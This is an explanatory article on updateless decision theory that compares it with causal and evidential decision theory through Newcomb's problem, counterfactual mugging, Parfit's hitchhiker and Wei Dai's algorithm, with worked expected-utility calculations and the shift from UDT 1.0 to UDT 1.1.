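# Updateless decision theory and logical dependence between an agent's policy and its world

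## What problem is updateless decision theory meant to solve?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under most theories of choice, an agent should learn what it can about its situation and then take the action that looks best given what it has learned. Under UDT, the agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned anything, even if its observations have since ruled out the events that made the plan attractive. Philosophers still dispute whether this is rational. UDT is meant to fix a defect in the two leading theories of choice, which is that an agent following either one can refuse an action that it would earlier have paid to commit itself to. This happens mostly when somebody can predict what the agent will do, or when a copy of the agent faces the same decision.

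### Agents, policies and expected utility

The agent in this literature is usually a deterministic computer program, so the same input always yields the same output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. The algorithm receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y, its decision. Answering "run S" doesn't settle which Y to return, because the question is what S should be. X is the agent's observation and Y is its action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.

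Suppose a program controls the roof of a greenhouse. Each evening it reads a barometer, which is either low or high, and then opens or closes the roof for the night. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account, is 0.3 for a low reading and a storm, 0.2 for a low reading and calm weather, 0.1 for a high reading and a storm, and 0.4 for a high reading and calm weather. Its utilities, which measure how good each outcome is, are 10 for an open roof on a calm night, 0 for an open roof in a storm, and 6 for a closed roof in any weather. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

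Now the barometer reads low. Updating means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the rest, so the remaining probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 for a storm and 0.4 for calm. Opening the roof has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and closing it has 6, so the program closes it. After a high reading, the probability of a storm is only 0.2 and opening the roof has an expected utility of 8, so the program opens it.

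The program could also have skipped the updating and compared whole policies by its prior:

| On a low reading | On a high reading | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| close | close | 6 |
| open | open | 6 |
| open | close | 5 |
| close | open | 7 |

Choosing the best policy for the program gives the same result as having it update on the reading, because what it does on a low reading doesn't affect what happens when the reading is high. The two methods can give different results if somebody reads the program's code and treats the greenhouse differently depending on the whole policy.

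An updateful decision theory judges actions only across worlds consistent with what the agent now knows, while an updateless one judges actions or policies by the prior, whatever the agent has observed. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early work appeared, defines UDT's optimal agent as the one whose policy is best as estimated by its prior beliefs.

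### Causal and evidential decision theory

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that an agent should maximise expected utility. The disagreement is about what "if" means in "the probability of this outcome if I do that". The "if" is necessary because an agent's choice can affect the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing.

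Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome is, given what it has observed and given that it takes the action. Writing x for the observation, a for an action, o for an outcome and U for utility, an EDT agent picks the action that maximises

Σₒ P(o | x, a) · U(o)

In words, it takes the action that would be the best news about the world.

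Causal decision theory (CDT) reads the "if" causally. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write its rule with an operator called "do", which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation:

Σₒ P(o | x, do(a)) · U(o)

The operator sets the action directly, recalculates whatever the action causally affects, and leaves everything else unchanged. A CDT agent therefore considers only the effects of its action and ignores anything else the action is evidence for. The two formulas give the same answer when an action correlates only with its own effects, as in the greenhouse roof example.

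### Newcomb's problem

They disagree on a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, a being or program that many sources call Omega, has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

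| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. With these sums, it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

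A CDT agent starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. No choice made now can cause p to change, so p is the same in both calculations:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is. This is a dominance argument, since the lower row of the table pays more in each column. The student's argument against studying had the same form, and it failed because studying affects whether he passes. Defenders of CDT answer that the agent's choice does not affect what is in the boxes. Their opponents point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million and two-boxers nearly always with $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual causal reply is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky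 and Soares think this reply begs the question. They argue that the predictor responds only to the decision it expects, regardless of how the agent reaches it.

Adopting EDT would solve Newcomb's problem, but EDT has trouble with other cases, such as the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a certain arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and escaping the cancer at 1,000,000. Refraining does nothing to prevent the cancer, yet an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT, including Ellery Eells, reply that an agent who already knows its own desires learns nothing more about the lesion from its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents following the versions of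 EDT built on this reply do smoke, but also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Many people want to one-box and to smoke, but neither theory in its standard form allows both. Yudkowsky and Soares find a clue in which contracts a CDT agent would sign. It would accept a binding contract to take one box that took effect before the predictor made its prediction, because signing would cause a favourable prediction. It would decline a contract never to smoke, because signing would not affect the lesion. The difference is that the prediction, unlike the lesion, depends on how the agent decides.

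### Dynamic inconsistency

The same contract shows that the CDT agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that, given the chance to commit early, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make when the time comes. Before the prediction, it values a commitment to one-boxing at $990,000 and a commitment to two-boxing at $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for a contract that binds it to one-box. Without a contract, it takes both boxes once the predictor has gone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the most popular formulation of dynamic consistency: if a plan is choosable at the start of a series of choices, its continuation is choosable at every later point.

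People can be dynamically inconsistent because of how they discount the future. LessWrong gives the example of someone who values $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, but much prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year runs out, that preference changes. Exponential discounting would remove this inconsistency. But no change in discounting would help the CDT agent in front of the boxes, because its preferences haven't changed.

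An EDT agent is consistent in Newcomb's problem, but it becomes inconsistent once it makes an observation that matters. In Derek Parfit's example, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take the hitchhiker to the city only in return for an honest promise of $1,000 on arrival, and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an EDT agent keeps the money because it already knows it is safe and has nothing to gain from paying. A CDT agent also keeps the money. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can promise honestly, and the driver usually leaves without them. If the driver judges true and false promises equally accurately, a hitchhiker who will pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one who promises falsely expects to lose $990,000. While still in the desert, either agent would therefore gladly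 bind itself to pay.

Whether this is a fault in the theories is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes, because each choice must be judged separately, in the circumstances in which the agent makes it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory whose followers should abandon it as soon as possible is a weak candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), an article in *Theory & Decision*, argues that the assumptions used to show that CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent also show this of every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates. The dynamic inconsistency of CDT and EDT is therefore not enough on its own to decide in favour of UDT. Anyone who wants consistency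 has to say which attractive principle to give up, and why consistency is worth the loss.

### When the agent is a program

Few people ever meet a predictor with a 99% record, but a program easily could, since anyone with a copy of its code can run it on the same input and see the output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two pictures of an agent. One is a person playing a video game, who stands outside the game and affects it only through the controller. The other is a robot inside the world it is trying to improve, made of the same parts as everything else there. The environment of such an agent may contain copies of it, good models of it, or people with access to its source code. In one of the paper's examples, an interviewer who can read a job applicant's code wants to hire a guard who would never steal.

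The problem also arises without a predictor, when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In a example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the same program runs on two machines, and each instance can cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The instances cannot communicate, so a CDT agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. David Lewis noted in 1979 that each player in such a game faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction.

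For agents of this kind, even the expected utility of an action is hard to define. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, attribute this to the loss of a clean separation between agent and environment, which most work in artificial intelligence had assumed. A program may also be able to modify itself, and Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, expects powerful AI systems to gain access to their source code or neural weights and do so. A dynamically inconsistent program has a reason to modify itself because it can foresee choices it would like to prevent. According to the LessWrong page, however, such modification is inherently risky.

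### Origins

UDT was developed on LessWrong in less than a year. On 19 March 2009, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* described a predictor that asks an agent for $100 after the agent has lost a coin toss. Agreeing to pay looks worthwhile before the toss but absurd after it. Eliezer Yudkowsky was developing timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of the computation it carries out, but had not yet published it. Wei Dai did not expect it to appear soon, and on 13 August 2009 posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with some of Dai's own. Yudkowsky published his account in 2010. In February of that year, Dai found a mistake in the first version of UDT, now known as UDT 1.0, which picks the best action for the observation received. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, picks the best whole policy. *Cheating Death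 in Damascus* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's later functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to TDT, and credits Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier with related ideas.

People who work on UDT have focused on three questions. The first is whether an agent weighing its options should consider only the worlds that its observations leave open, or also those that they have ruled out. The second is what in a world depends on the agent's choice, if this can include a prediction made yesterday but not a lesion. The third is whether an agent needs a new theory at all, or could keep an ordinary one and rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rewriting may not be enough, because a CDT agent that could modify itself would stop using CDT in future dilemmas but would keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under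 way.

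## What does an agent lose by considering only worlds that fit its observations?

### Counterfactual mugging

The greenhouse program lost nothing by updating on the barometer, but an agent does lose by updating in Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. In the version that Demski analyses, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $10.

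Under the prior, the two policies are worth:

Pay: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45

Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

An agent that updates on heads gets different sums:

Pay: 1 × (−10) + 0 × 100 = −10

Refuse: 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0

Updating doubles the weight on heads and removes the term 0.5 × 100, which was the only reason to pay. The removal alone makes the agent refuse. An agent that dropped the tails term without rescaling the rest would compare −5 with 0 and still refuse, because rescaling multiplies both totals by the same number.

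CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay the $10, because once the predictor has asked for it, they have no chance of receiving the $100. According to LessWrong, both would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand, so this is another case of dynamic inconsistency.

Nesov set the stakes at $100 and $10,000, which gives a policy of paying an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, and ruled out several easier reasons to pay. An agent with advance notice could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but in *Counterfactual Mugging* the agent hears of the game only after the toss. The predictor is honest and will never come back, so the agent can't benefit from a reputation for paying. The agent also can't reason that it collects the money in another branch of a quantum multiverse, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches.

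A good judge of character can replace the perfect predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game they consider equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes it best for him to be honest, and Alice loses p² dollars. They play only once. Bob is in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

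Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer from her silence that she holds a high one, set p to 1 and cost her $1. Her expected loss before the draw is therefore 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's best choice of p is 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. A policy of hiding low cards thus costs her 25 cents when she draws a low card and saves her 75 cents when she draws a high one. If she updates on having drawn the low card, she ignores the 75 cents and shows the card.

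An agent that counts worlds that its observations have ruled out must count all of them, including any that favor refusing to pay. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, that rewards anyone who would have refused to pay the original predictor. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise the original predictor, and No-mega's reward is also $100. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p, so an updateless agent pays only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. It applies this test even after seeing the original predictor step out of the box.

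### Parfit's hitchhiker

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is a more ordinary predictor. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent his career studying facial expressions. Yudkowsky points out that the driver's motives are understandable, because he wants $1,000 for his trouble and doesn't want to have to sue for it. What the hitchhiker would do in the city determines both whether the driver gets his money and what the hitchhiker can sincerely believe in the desert. That belief shows on the hitchhiker's face.

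With the 99% accurate driver from before, the expected losses under the prior divide as follows:

| Policy on reaching the city | Loss from reaching the city | Loss from dying in the desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $10,990 |
| Keep the money | 0.01 × $0 = $0 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | $990,000 |

A hitchhiker who has arrived sees the city. Updating on this removes the desert column, which contains the whole advantage of paying. In the remaining column, paying loses $1,000 and not paying loses nothing, so CDT and EDT agents keep the money. An updateless agent works out that the best policy is to pay on seeing the city, and seeing the city doesn't change that calculation.

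With these stakes, a policy of paying has the lower expected loss as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

### Why timeless decision theory pays the driver but not the mugger

Agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) update on what they see but still pay the driver. According to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a TDT agent considers each output that its computation could return and works out afresh everything that would follow, including facts it already knows. The hitchhiker knows that it is in the city, but it is there only because the driver foresaw that it would pay. If its computation had returned "refuse", the driver would have left it in the desert. With a driver who never errs, the agent in the city therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and it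 pays. It doesn't need to have promised itself earlier that it would pay, and it would pay even if the driver had made the prediction without its knowledge.

This recomputation doesn't lead a TDT agent to pay the mugger. The coin would have landed heads whatever the agent's computation returned, so the agent holds that fact fixed. The predictor gives no reward on heads, so the agent calculates that paying would lose $10. The predictor's calculation after tails depends on the agent's output, but the agent no longer considers the tails world. In July 2009 Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general theory that would make an agent pay in this case. According to LessWrong, a TDT agent does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far, while a UDT agent does what it would have committed to before observing anything.

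Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry on a reference site, distinguishes TDT from updateless theories by the problems each is suited to. TDT suits problems where the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually receives, while updateless theories suit problems where the payoff may depend on how the agent would behave given any input. The coin problem is of the second kind, because after tails the reward depends on how the agent would answer a request that nobody makes.

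### Nesov's explanation

Nesov gave a more general account of the trouble in 2009. Suppose an agent sends a perfect copy of itself away on a spaceship. As long as neither receives anything from outside, the two run identical computations and make the same decisions. They still make the same decisions if both receive the same news at the same point. But if the agent learns something that the copy does not, it can't use that knowledge, or any conclusion it draws from it, to determine what the copy will do. Nesov thought that the same limit applied in the mugging. The agent wants its choice to determine what happens in the tails world, so it can't base that choice on an observation made only in the heads world.

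The argument works for the spaceship. If only the agent on the ground sees a red light, its response to the light and the copy's response to darkness are outputs for different inputs, so they need not match.

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor finds out what the agent would do on heads by running or analysing the agent's program on the message the agent would receive: "the coin landed heads, please pay $10". It does this in the tails world, where the message is false. An agent that updates on the message and refuses therefore makes the predictor predict a refusal, which forfeits the $100. This agent has as much influence over the tails world as one that pays, but it ignores the effects of that influence when choosing because it has concluded that the tails world does not exist.

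The agent might also be wrong to conclude this. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the idea that an agent facing a predictor should suspect that it is the predictor's simulation. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a probability of 0.5 to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is better in expectation by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so a CDT agent takes one box.

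The same reasoning applies to the mugging. An agent that hears "heads" could be the real agent after heads or a simulated one after tails. If it thinks these are equally likely and cares about the real agent's money, then under CDT paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, the same as under the prior. The agent has updated on everything it heard, but it still pays because hearing "heads" didn't rule out tails.

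Whether this works in general depends on how the agent assigns the probabilities. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box at random or simulate the agent. Philosophers disagree about such cases. One common rule gives the agent a 1/3 probability of being the simulation, and another gives 1/4. With $1,000,000 at stake, both rules lead to one-boxing. If the prize were only $2,500, one-boxing would still be the better policy by the prior, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625, but a CDT agent would take one box only if it used the 1/3 rule.

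Cooper and colleagues generalise that rule and prove that the best policy according to the prior is always among those a CDT agent could choose, as long as the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If a tiny change of policy can make the predictor's behaviour jump, then in some cases no reasonable set of beliefs about being simulated would lead a CDT agent to choose the best policy. The usual conclusion that updating agents refuse the mugger therefore assumes that the agent is sure it isn't part of a prediction.

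### When updating costs nothing

Dai's first post on UDT, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, included a test for when an agent may ignore the worlds it has ruled out. The post represents each possible world as a program, which may call the agent's program S. When S receives an observation X, it can safely ignore any world that never calls S with X and is logically independent of S's output for X, meaning that nothing in that world would be different if S answered X differently. The greenhouse worlds with a high barometer pass both parts of the test when the reading is low. The tails world in the mugging might pass the first part, since the predictor may be able to work out S's answer without running S, but it fails the second because the reward depends on what S would answer.

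If all the ruled-out worlds pass, an agent that never updates will act just like one that does. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, a program gives a probability that it will be red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The program sees the earlier draws but, instead of updating on them, looks for the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. That policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those still in the urn, as an updating program would. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and the program's first three answers are 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8. Its final score is about −7.98, whereas a program that ignored the draws and always answered 0.5 would have scored −10, so an updateless agent can make full use of what it observes. It gives the same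 answers as an updating agent here because its score after one sequence of draws doesn't depend on what it would have said after another, which lets it choose each answer separately.

Demski expresses a similar test as a sum over observations. Let φ stand for the supposition that the agent's policy gives a certain action in response to a certain observation. With x for an observation and U for utility, as before,

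E(U | φ) = Σₓ P(x | φ) · E(U | φ, x)

Each possible observation contributes one branch to the sum, which is the probability of that observation multiplied by the expected utility if it occurs. An agent can attend to its own branch alone if φ makes a negligible difference to the expected utility of the other branches and to the probability of every branch. The hitchhiker and the mugging each violate one of these conditions:

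| Problem | Effect of the choice on the value of other branches | Effect of the choice on the probabilities of branches |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, low reading | none | none |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | tails is worth $100 if the agent pays and $0 if it refuses | none |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | none: dying in the desert costs $1,000,000 either way | reaching the city has a probability of 0.99 if the agent pays and 0.01 if it refuses |

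TDT and UDT also differ on this point in these examples. The TDT hitchhiker takes account of how its choice affected its chance of reaching the city, but it cannot take account of a gain in a branch it has ruled out. *Two Types of Updatelessness* observes that in the mugging, all the gains go to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

An updating agent can have reason to avoid free information when its choice affects the probabilities of branches. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good holds that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. Schwarz discusses an apparent counterexample, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing and the predictor has taken into account how it will respond to what it sees. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because it then knows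 what the opaque box contains. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the EDT agent prefers not to look. An agent with a fixed policy of taking one box could look without losing anything. Schwarz points out that the example doesn't refute Good's theorem if a properly stated decision problem requires the possible states of the world to be probabilistically independent of the agent's acts. The example violates that requirement because the contents of the opaque box are correlated with the agent's choice.

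### A coin of unknown bias

An agent may be free to discard some of the worlds it has ruled out but not others. Demski shows this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand. The predictor lets the agent watch some trial flips, then makes the flip that counts, gets heads and asks for $10. How much the agent should learn from the trial flips depends on how the predictor decides whether to pay out after tails.

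In the first version, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after the trial flips it actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads on the final flip, given those trial flips. A policy of paying after them is worth

−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h

so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. When all biases are equally likely to begin with, n heads in a row make the probability of another head (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight straight heads, h is 9/10 and paying is worth $1. After nine, h is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten, h is 11/12, paying loses about 83 cents on average, and the agent should refuse. In all these sums the agent learns from the trial flips but not from the final one. When the predictor asks for the money, the agent knows that the coin landed heads, and yet it uses 9/10 or 11/12 for h instead of 1.

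In the second version, the predictor pays out $100 after tails with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, taken across all the trial results that could have occurred, not just those the agent saw. Suppose a particular set of results has prior probability q. Deciding to pay after those results raises the overall chance by q. Tails has a prior probability of 0.5, because the possible biases average out, so the decision adds 0.5 × q × 100 = 50q to the agent's expected utility. The expected cost is 10 × q × h, which is at most 10q. The agent should therefore pay regardless of what the trial flips showed, even after ten heads in a row.

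In the first version, the agent's choice after one set of trial flips doesn't affect the payout in worlds where the trial flips came out differently, so it can discard those worlds, just as the greenhouse program discarded the high readings. In the second version, that choice affects the payout in all of those worlds. Demski concludes that an agent choosing the best whole policy will act as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when the predictor's reasoning takes that information into account. But the agent sees the same flips and hears the same request in both versions, so it has to know how the predictor works to choose well.

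## How does updateless decision theory choose a policy?

### Dai's algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* sets out a complete decision algorithm that includes Dai's test for which worlds an agent may ignore. Before the agent starts, its programmer gives it a list of world programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each program takes no inputs, represents one way the world might be and contains the agent's own computation. The greenhouse program would need four world programs, one for each combination of barometer reading and weather. A program's execution history is the complete record of what it does when it runs, which Dai writes as E₁ for P₁, E₂ for P₂ and so on. The programmer also gives the agent a utility function U, which scores whole lists of histories and so ranks the ways all the worlds could turn out together.

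Suppose an agent with source code S now receives an observation X. It decides in four steps:

1. It lists the outputs Y that it could return.
2. For each Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X, and estimates how probable each list of execution histories would then be. Dai calls this distribution P_Y.
3. For each Y, it calculates the expected utility Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …), summed over all the possible lists.
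4. It returns the Y with the highest total.

The agent uses the observation only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. It never rules out a world or gives one more weight because of what it has seen.

These steps don't mention a prior over worlds because Dai puts it in the utility function. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum:

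U(E₁, E₂, …) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

Here each u scores the history of a single world, and the weights w are the prior probabilities of the worlds, while P_Y covers uncertainty about what each program will do when it runs. An agent could also have preferences that no weighted sum can express, such as wanting two worlds to turn out alike. Dai suggests that the list should by default include every mathematical structure, since nobody can rule out that all of them physically exist.

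### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai writes out the counterfactual mugging with Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, and gives the agent a starting balance of $100. There are two world programs, each with a weight of 0.5. If the predictor is never wrong, they end like this:

| World program | What it does | Final balance if S pays on "heads" | Final balance if S refuses on "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
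| Heads | runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S pays | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | runs the predictor on S and "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that S pays | $10,100 | $100 |

With a dollar worth one unit of utility, the agent compares:

Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

The agent does this sum after it has received the input "heads", and it pays.

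The predictor needn't be perfect. Let p be the probability that it forecasts payment if the agent pays, and r the probability that it forecasts payment if the agent refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r. The agent should therefore pay whenever p exceeds r by more than 0.01, so at these stakes the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss.

### The mathematical intuition component

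To find p and r, the agent has to examine the predictor's code and judge how the predictor's forecast would vary with the agent's answer. In Dai's algorithm, a component called the "mathematical intuition" does this and supplies the distribution P_Y in the second step.

If the predictor calls S on the input "heads", the agent can easily work out the effect of each possible answer by tracing it through the rest of the program. But the predictor might instead contain a program with a different name and code that always gives the same output as S. An agent that searched the tails program for calls to S would find none and conclude that its answer made no difference there. The agent has to use its mathematical intuition to recognise that the two programs are equivalent, and treat the forecast as depending on its answer.

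The component must also assign probabilities to the consequences of answers that the agent will not give. S is deterministic, so it has only one possible output on the input "heads", and the supposition that it returns anything else is mathematically false. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes that the component can reason from such a supposition but doesn't explain how. It describes uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem and treats even the use of expected utility for such uncertainty as a placeholder. Later writers have tried to replace the component with a search for proofs or with estimates of influence.

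The algorithm makes no definite recommendation until somebody specifies its mathematical intuition. A programmer could make the agent refuse the mugger by installing an intuition on which p equals r, and nothing else in the algorithm would prevent this. The $5,050 figure therefore shows what a UDT agent would do if it judged the predictor correctly, but doesn't show that it could make that judgement.

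Writing the utility function poses a similar problem for the programmer, because people care about the physical universe but the agent needs preferences about programs. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, so faithfully translating preferences about the universe into preferences about that program would lead to good decisions in the universe. Dai considers how to do this translation a second major open problem.

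The mathematical intuition plays a smaller role in Dai's urn example, because nobody predicts the agent. The world program takes a number from 1 to 10! (3,628,800) that sets the order of the balls. S could deduce the rule that matches Bayesian updating, or approximate it by generating many random functions from lists of colours to predictions, computing each one's average score over all the orders, and using one that scores well.

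Both methods search for a whole policy, but the algorithm Dai stated chooses a single output for the current observation. Dai mistakenly assumed in the first version of UDT that choosing a policy and choosing a single output would always give the same answer.

### UDT 1.0: the best action for one observation

The original algorithm, UDT 1.0, is easiest to understand by comparison with evidential decision theory. Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(x) is its action on observing x. Let E(U | …) be expected utility under the prior, given whatever follows the bar. "Argmaxₐ" means the action a that maximizes the expression that follows it.

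EDT: argmaxₐ E(U | x, a)

UDT 1.0: argmaxₐ E(U | π(x) = a)

An EDT agent assumes that it has seen x and that it does a. A UDT 1.0 agent assumes only that its policy answers x with a, which can be true in worlds where x never happens. For example, an agent in the tails world may well have a policy of paying on heads. LessWrong describes UDT as closer to EDT than to CDT in how it treats consequences, since UDT conditions on the choice rather than modeling it as an outside intervention.

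The definition looks circular, because the agent finds its policy by calculating what to expect if it has that policy. According to Demski, a programmer can resolve the circularity with a quine, a program that can produce its own source code and so can refer to itself. Inside the expectation, the agent uses π as a name for whatever its policy turns out to be. Until the agent works out what it will do, it can treat "π(x) = a" as possible for every action a.

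To evaluate an action in response to one observation, the agent also needs beliefs about what it does in response to all the other observations. LessWrong compares these beliefs to a person's knowledge that they are unlikely to walk into a wall at the next opportunity. In the greenhouse example, these beliefs don't affect the decision. Closing the roof on a low reading is better by 1 whatever the program expects to do on a high reading, so it can choose its action for each reading separately.

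### The red and green buttons

The greenhouse shortcut fails in a problem that Demski uses. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

The agent should press green twice. But suppose that it uses UDT 1.0 and that its prior assigns probability q to its pressing red on the other occasion, whatever it does on this one. Pressing red is then worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red if q is more than 2/3. At q = 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green only $2. If the agent reasons like this both times, it presses red twice, as it thought likely, and collects $5.

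This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only its own move. The players are two instances of one agent and want the same thing. Both pressing green is also an equilibrium and yields twice as much, but neither instance can reach it by changing only its own move.

The problem arises only because the agent receives different information on each occasion. If the two occasions looked identical, a single entry in its policy would cover both. The agent would then be choosing between $5 and $10, and UDT 1.0 would press green every time.

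The other instance can be hypothetical. In a version from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay the chosen amount only if the two answers match. A UDT 1.0 agent that is more than two-thirds sure its counterpart chooses $10 will also choose $10.

If the agent thought that its two answers were equally likely to match whichever button it pressed, it would press green, because a match on green pays more. But giving an agent better beliefs about how its answers are related doesn't work in general, as the problem that led Dai to revise the theory shows. In that problem, a predictor copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently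 and nothing if they choose the same.

If copy 1 believes that its answer will match copy 2's, both options look worthless. If it believes that the answers will differ, both options look equally good, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 has the same code and reasons the same way, so it chooses A too and they get nothing. Neither belief leads copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B.

### UDT 1.1: the best whole policy

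Dai's correction was to have the agent put its observation aside, compare complete policies, and look up its observation only after it has found the best one:

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax_π E(U | the agent's policy is π)

On observing x, the agent then does π*(x). For the buttons, it compares four policies:

| First time | Second time | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| green | green | $10 |
| red | red | $5 |
| green | red | $0 |
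| red | green | $0 |

An agent using updateless decision theory chooses the first row and presses green on both occasions. The probability q is no longer needed, because each row already includes the agent's action on the other occasion.

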